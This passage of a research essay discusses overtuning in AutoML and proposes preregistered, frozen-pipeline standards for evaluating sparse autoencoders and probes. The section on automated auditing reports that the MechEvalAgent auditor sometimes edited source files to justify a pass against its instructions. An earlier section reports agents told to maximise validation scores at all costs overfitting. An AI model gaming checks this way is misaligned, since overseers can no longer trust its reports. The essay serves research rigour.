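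which compares the current choice with the best of all the choices so far. Suppose the test error starts at 20%, falls to 15%, and then rises to 17% when the search switches to a configuration with a lower validation error. Overtuning is 2 points. Dividing by the 5 points that the search had gained gives a relative overtuning of 0.4. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the starting one.

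Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of searches. About 60% of searches showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the final configuration was worse than the first. These figures exclude the 38.5% of searches that hardly improved on the starting configuration. Longer searches were more likely to overtune, although the effect levelled off. More data and repeated cross-validation both reduced overtuning.

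Probes seem especially exposed to this, because researchers often train them on small datasets. The smallest datasets that Schneider and colleagues varied in detail had 500 examples, while Kantamneni and colleagues chose between probes using as few as two examples.

Evidence from 2026 is more reassuring about long searches than about unequal ones. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately broke the usual rule and chose hyperparameters by test score. They trained 36,000 models across eight architectures and five datasets. Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language dataset. An architecture's rank changed in only 2 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dataset when every architecture was tuned this way, but when only one was, it overtook a rival in 18 of the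 40. They tested only random search, and a search that learns from earlier scores might overfit more.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found that their own comparison had been unequal. Their AutoML tool, Orcetra, had apparently beaten two established systems on 57.1% of 513 datasets, with a nominal budget of 60 seconds per dataset for all three systems. However, Orcetra chose models by their test scores, and it checked the clock only between models. It used a median of 120 seconds, while its competitors used 62 and 70. When Zhang and Zhao fixed both problems and reran 143 of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly ahead of either competitor. They attribute 4.8 percentage points of the drop to selection on the test set and most of the rest to the extra computing time.

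AI agents don't necessarily overfit their validation data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents search for good models on eight tasks, then summarised each result in a short prompt for a new agent that had never seen the validation data. Prompts of 32 tokens were enough to largely reproduce the performance, so the successful recipes can't have depended on many details of the validation set. When the researchers instead gave agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints, and the new agents couldn't reproduce those gains. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also found that validation and test results improved together over 200 trials of an ordinary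 automatic search.

### Where the parallel breaks down

AutoML researchers could test these claims because they agreed on how to score a model. People build image classifiers to label new images correctly, and anyone can measure how well a classifier does this on labelled images left out of its training. SAE researchers have no such test outside artificial data.

The difference becomes clearer if we split the score that a pipeline maximises into three parts:

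$$M(\theta) = G(\theta) + b(\theta) + \varepsilon(\theta)$$

Here $G$ is the true quality of the tool that settings $\theta$ produce, $\varepsilon$ is noise from a limited evaluation, and $b$ is the systematic gap between what the metric measures and what we want. In AutoML, $b$ is usually small, and overtuning comes from $\varepsilon$. Cross-validation, more data and extra seeds reduce $\varepsilon$ but don't change $b$.

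Suppose one SAE has a true quality of 0.8 and another has a true quality of 0.6, but the metric overrates the second by 0.3 and measures the first correctly. Without noise, every laboratory will measure 0.8 and 0.9 and choose the worse SAE. Reconstruction error also favors the worse SAE when L0 is too low. Held-out text doesn't expose the mistake, because a dictionary of mixed concepts can also reconstruct new text well. The short-prompt test that Bertran and colleagues used wouldn't expose it either, since a new agent could follow the same recipe and get the same flawed dictionary.

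A strong random baseline is also harder to interpret for SAEs than for NAS. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with soft-frozen ones, which had to stay close to random starting directions. The fully trained SAEs scored only 2.3% higher, in relative terms, on automatic interpretability. In NAS, a gap that small means the search added little accuracy, but for SAEs it could mean either that training added little or that the metric can't detect what training added.

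The parallel is closer for probes, which have labels. If a team only wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, test performance is nearly the right score, and most lessons from AutoML apply directly. But if the team wants to claim that the model uses the information the probe found, $b$ may be large again, because a probe can be accurate even when the model ignores that information.

Artificial activations have known true directions, so $b$ can be small, but only for that kind of data. NAS had a milder version of this problem. Lindauer and Hutter complained that after more than 300 papers, the field still relied mainly on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank, which they compared to testing on a training set of two examples. NAS researchers could add more labeled datasets, but the language models that SAE researchers can add to their benchmarks don't come with lists of their true concepts.

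## What a hands-off standard would have to specify

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, so no standard could certify that an SAE has found them. A standard could instead require teams to settle their decisions before the reported run, disclose the decisions already built into the code, and measure how much the result depends on both. The protocol below is a proposal that combines practices from separate studies, and nobody has tested the combination.

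### Inputs and metric

The team would first register the model, layer, data and metric, so that it could not train probes at five layers and report only the best one. Because one model name can cover several versions, Vaccaro's template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* asks for the exact checkpoint and any reduction in its numerical precision. The team could register the layer as a number or as a rule that code can follow. For a probe, it would also register the labels, negative examples and data split.

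The metric needs a pass mark. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) preregistered three studies of whether networks trained on simulated fluid flow represent physical quantities. One study looked for directions along which moving an activation changes a single property of the flow. Modgil required such a direction for the shape of the flow to appear in at least four of five new training runs. It appeared in three, which could easily have sounded like success without a pass mark.

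A pass mark means little if an untrained network can reach it, so the team should try the metric on a random baseline before registering it. In Modgil's tests, one direction in an untrained network had a correlation of 0.948 with the flow's energy.

Modgil also locked the test data in two of the studies. The loading code opened the data only if the request came from the frozen evaluation script and the preregistration was unchanged. This prevents accidental peeking, but someone could still cheat by rewriting the loading code.

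### Frozen code and constants

Next, the team would freeze the code, including every rule constant, and publish its hash, a short string computed from the files that changes if any character in them does. Readers can then check that the released code is the code the team froze, and that nobody changed a smoothing factor, for example, after seeing the results. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the analysis stops if any script no longer matches its recorded hash. The hash should also cover the software libraries, since a change of framework alone lowered the score of AlgoPerf's winning algorithm.

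A hash doesn't show when someone computed it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* acknowledges that only a private repository records the time of its freeze. A team in that position could run the study before freezing the code. Registering the hash with an outside body, such as the Open Science Framework's public registry of research plans, would prevent this. A team could still register ten pipelines and publish only the one that worked, so the registry would have to show all ten.

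Freezing should also catch honest mistakes. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), which studies automated strategy search, the software reads the frozen constants from a record so nobody has to retype them. Automated tests also check that each experimental condition differs from its comparison only in the setting under study. In an SAE comparison, such a test would detect if someone had changed the warm-up along with the activation function.

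### Failed runs and restarts

Suppose a new SAE type scores 0.85 in 16 runs and collapses to 0.10 in another four, while an older type scores 0.80 every time. The new type scores 0.05 higher than the older one if the team drops the collapsed runs, but averages 0.70, or 0.10 lower, if the team keeps them. A team that decides after seeing the scores can choose whichever result it prefers.

The protocol should define failure numerically, such as explained variance below zero, and require the team to report every failure. The team could restart a run only for a reason unrelated to its score, such as a power cut, and would have to reuse the seed and log the restart. In *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of actions, the researchers protected the registered run with a one-time marker and disclosed two restarts.

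The standard would also have to specify how to record missing measurements. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recorded 18 of 90,000 cases as unavailable, instead of scoring them zero, because they had no latent eligible for the analysis. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) counts a prediction as unscoreable if the experiment fails a validity check. These categories keep broken measurements from counting as evidence, but a team could also use them to hide bad results, so the validity check must not depend on whether the result is favourable.

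Even a preset rule for rejecting analyses can skew the results. In his study of circuits, Mahale used a threshold that rejected 0.3% of the analyses with one metric and 77.9% of those with another. As a result, one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of the surviving analyses, compared with 25% in the original design. Mahale reports the rejection rate for each metric, and an SAE standard should require the same.

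### Development runs

The team would also disclose how many configurations it tried before freezing one, on which models, and what happened to the rest. This would reveal any tuning behind the constants. Researchers using Vaccaro's template report a similar history. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know, because the researcher may have picked that prompt because it gave the expected result.

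Labeling results helps keep development separate from testing. Modgil marks every result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc. After one exploratory stage, Modgil doubled the minimum effect required for a direction to count as steerable, but recorded the change before scoring anything against the new minimum. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), which examines automated interpretability scores, writes out the possible outcomes in advance and lists the analyses that its preregistration did not cover.

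The rule that teams log every run is probably the hardest to enforce, because a team can leave runs out and nobody can find them by inspecting the released code.

### How many seeds

Take an invented example in which two SAE types have average scores of 0.80 and 0.82 over five seeds each, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.02\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.0126$$

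The difference of 0.02 is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and with so few seeds, significance at the 5% level requires about 2.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.009 to 0.049, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one more than twice what the team measured.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the difference $\Delta$ that the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, each type needs about

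$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 0.02^2}{0.02^2} \approx 16$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With five seeds, the chance is only about 29%. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 63 seeds per type, so a standard can't prescribe one number for every study. It can require the team to estimate $\sigma$ during development, state the smallest difference it cares about and calculate $n$ before the reported run.

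Measuring all-or-nothing outcomes also requires many seeds. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 20 SAEs at each of ten settings on artificial data, and none recovered all the true directions. For a single setting, zero successes in 20 runs is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The protocol must also determine which seeds are used. A team that trained 20 SAEs of one type and reported only the best five would raise the average by about 1.2 standard deviations. In the example, that is 0.024, more than the difference between the two types. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* solves this by computing the seeds from the hash of the registered protocol and a random value that becomes available only after registration, so nobody can try the seeds beforehand.

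### Held-out models

The team would then run the frozen pipeline on models it did not use during development, preferably from other families, to catch constants that suit only the development models. Testing more models also makes a chance win less likely. If two SAE types are equally good, the registered favourite still wins on all of three independent models one time in eight, but on all of five only about 3% of the time. Models that share an architecture and training data provide weaker evidence because their results are not independent.

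The team has to say in advance what should carry over to a new model. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that focus on the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models. The heads appeared at similar points in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied more. A pipeline that always reads layer 12 could therefore examine different parts of the computation in different models. For SAEs, it makes more sense to test whether the ranking of two SAE types carries over than to expect the latents to match.

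The team should also define what counts as a failed replication. Mahale has preregistered a repeat of the circuit study on Pythia-160M, with criteria for replication and refutation, but has not run it yet.

### Sensitivity to the constants

Finally, the team would change the constants and rerun the pipeline, so that no result rests on one lucky number. Barez and colleagues propose a simple measure, where $M(\omega)$ is the score under configuration $\omega$:

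$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max_\omega M(\omega) - \min_\omega M(\omega)}{\text{mean of } M(\omega)}$$

If scores range from 0.76 to 0.84 with a mean of 0.80, the sensitivity is 0.10. This measure picks up noise as well as real effects, and it tends to grow with the number of configurations. Suppose a team halves and doubles each of seven constants and trains one SAE for each of the 14 variants. If the constants have no effect and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.02, the expected sensitivity is still about 0.085. Averaging five seeds for each variant reduces it to about 0.04. The standard would therefore have to fix the list of variants and the number of seeds, and compare the result with the value expected from noise.

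### Equal budgets, preregistration and multiverse analysis

Three simpler practices address parts of the same problem, and none of them requires full automation:

| Practice | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets | One method wins because it had more attempts | The search ranges suit one method better |
| Preregistration | The team chooses its analysis after seeing the results | The registered analysis is unrepresentative |
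| Multiverse analysis | The team reports only a favourable analysis | The set includes poor alternatives or omits good ones |
| Frozen pipeline | Someone changes a setting during the run | The constants suit only the development models |

Equal budgets are the easiest to adopt, and they would be more informative if papers reported expected performance at each budget. Preregistration has the longest record. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies in the social sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This may be because preregistration leaves less room for selective analysis, but researchers who preregister may also differ from those who don't. Organisers of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried preregistered submissions in 2020 and 2021, with reviewers judging each plan before anyone knew the results.

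A preregistered study still tests only one combination of the possible choices. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a bias towards a number mentioned beforehand, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. The effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have preregistered any of these combinations, followed the plan honestly and reached a conclusion that most of the others contradict.

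A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports the range of results. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the idea to machine learning and found that claims about which optimiser is better depend heavily on the learning rate. An SAE multiverse with three learning rates, three L0 targets, two schedules and three datasets would take 270 runs, with five seeds per combination. At Karvonen's price for Gemma-2-2B, training them would cost about $54, although evaluation could cost far more.

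Someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect. It adds that AI-generated multiverses could make selective reporting easier by supplying many results to choose from. Mahale addresses this by citing a published source for every option and accepting a claim only if a large enough share of the combinations supports it. At the loosest tolerance, the required share was 80%, about twice the share that supported the most common claim about the circuit.

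Mahale's results also show that it is hard to guess which setting a standard should fix. The method of disabling connections and the choice of replacement inputs together explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size. The evaluation metric explained only 0.7% but had the largest effect on the final claim, so a standards body that looked only at circuit size would have fixed the wrong setting. It seems better to use the frozen pipeline for the main result and run a small multiverse of variants alongside it.

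### Reporting variation instead of removing it

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, makes the best case for reporting variation. It treats circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem and studies methods that score each connection in a model by its effect on the output, average the scores over many inputs and keep the most important connections. When the researchers calculated the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

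They then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original examples with replacement and ran the whole discovery procedure on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections found in both by the number found in at least one. This ratio, called the Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

The average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections share about 14. The average was higher when the researchers generated fresh examples (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799).

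Changing the settings had a larger effect. On a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to name a later year than the one in the prompt, six of seven configurations found circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20. One of the six was the most typical circuit, and the other five overlapped with it by between 0.086 and 0.571. Their error rates give almost no reason to prefer one over another, so a standard that prescribed one configuration would present an arbitrary choice as a finding.

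The average Jaccard index of 0.561 from resampling is well below the tentative stability threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues propose. For circuits of 20 connections, reaching 0.8 means sharing about 18. The threshold shouldn't be applied to SAEs without new evidence. Two seeds on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of only about 0.27, yet the unshared latents may contribute little to reconstruction. An SAE standard could require reporting the seed-stability score, with separate figures for common and rare latents, without setting a pass mark yet.

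### What software can check

Software can enforce the mechanical rules completely. It can compare hashes and registration dates, count the seeds, and reject a report if any planned run is missing. It can also check the paper's text. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), one automated check fails if the paper omits a limitation that the researchers registered before collecting data. Another compares numbers in the text with the stored results.

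MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents described in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), goes further and reruns the research. It checks whether the conclusions fit the evidence, runs the code, attempts an independent replication without seeing the original report, and tests whether the findings hold for new data or another model. It records the answers on a yes-or-no checklist. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues tested it on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating published work and ten answering open-ended questions, and people wrote the other ten.

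Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence. Checks of how well the code ran failed 60% of the time on average. These rates don't measure how many findings were wrong, because one failed item counted against a project, and an item passed only if it passed in all three evaluation runs. If each run wrongly failed a sound item 5% of the time, three independent runs would fail it 14% of the time. Many of the errors were also minor, such as mismatched array sizes that the research agent fixed a few steps later.

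Other problems were more serious. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report did not mention this. The human expert who reviewed the project missed the omission.

MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checklist answers, while versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45%. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts identified, plus 51 that they had missed. The comparison is somewhat weak, because the experts were three of the paper's authors and only one of them reviewed each project. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-written ones.

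The auditor also needs supervision. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues responded with strict file permissions and version control. An automatic auditor should therefore have read-only access to the frozen code, and people should review its findings. Neither the auditor nor the reviewers can detect development runs that a team never recorded, and a successful rerun doesn't show that the metric measures the right thing.

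### Objections to a standard

A frozen pipeline can penalise methods that need other settings. Plascencia followed a published protocol that fixed the data generator, the optimiser and the definition of success. The SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but recovered few true directions. The protocol prescribed plain L1 SAEs, so this result is little evidence about TopK or Matryoshka SAEs. The protocol also wasted compute by requiring the optimiser to process the whole training set at every step, and one setting took about ten hours. In a test labelled as a departure from the protocol, Plascencia switched to small batches, and the SAEs reached a similar result in under ten minutes.

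A standard can handle this by letting each method's inventor supply a recipe, as long as every method gets the same tuning budget. It can also allow labelled departures like Plascencia's. If a new method wins with its own recipe but loses with the common one, readers should see both results.

A standard can also make everyone repeat the same error. Chanin tested the SAEBench metrics on artificial data and included a perfect SAE built from the true directions. On spurious correlation removal (SCR) with ten latents deleted, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents deleted, SCR scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely the dictionary matched the true directions. If a standard had required that version of SCR when SAEBench appeared, laboratories might have consistently chosen the worse SAEs and been reassured by their agreement.

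Testing metrics on cases with known answers reduces this risk but can't remove it, because artificial data may differ from real activations. Standardising as little as possible therefore seems wise. Lan and colleagues argue for minimal guidelines that remain open to revision, and cite as a precedent MIAME, a biology standard that specifies the minimum information researchers must report about a microarray experiment. A similar standard for SAEs would let each team choose its metric but require the team to disclose it and test it against a random baseline and, where possible, a perfect SAE.

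The remaining objection is that fixed rules discourage expert judgement. An expert who sees a training run collapse can often work out why, but can't apply the obvious fix if the pipeline is frozen. Lan and colleagues also worry that a study can look rigorous just because it passed a checklist. Both concerns are reasonable, and experts found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed.

The protocol lets experts explore freely before the freeze and criticise the result afterwards. During exploration, Modgil found a direction that predicted the shape of the flow almost perfectly, but moving activations along it changed nothing. Modgil reports this as an exploratory finding, and it is arguably one of the most useful results in the study. If an expert finds a fix after the freeze, the team can register a new version and test it on fresh models. That takes time and money that would be poorly spent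 in early research. The full protocol makes more sense for claims that other people will rely on, such as that one SAE type is better than another or that a probe is accurate enough to use as a safety monitor.
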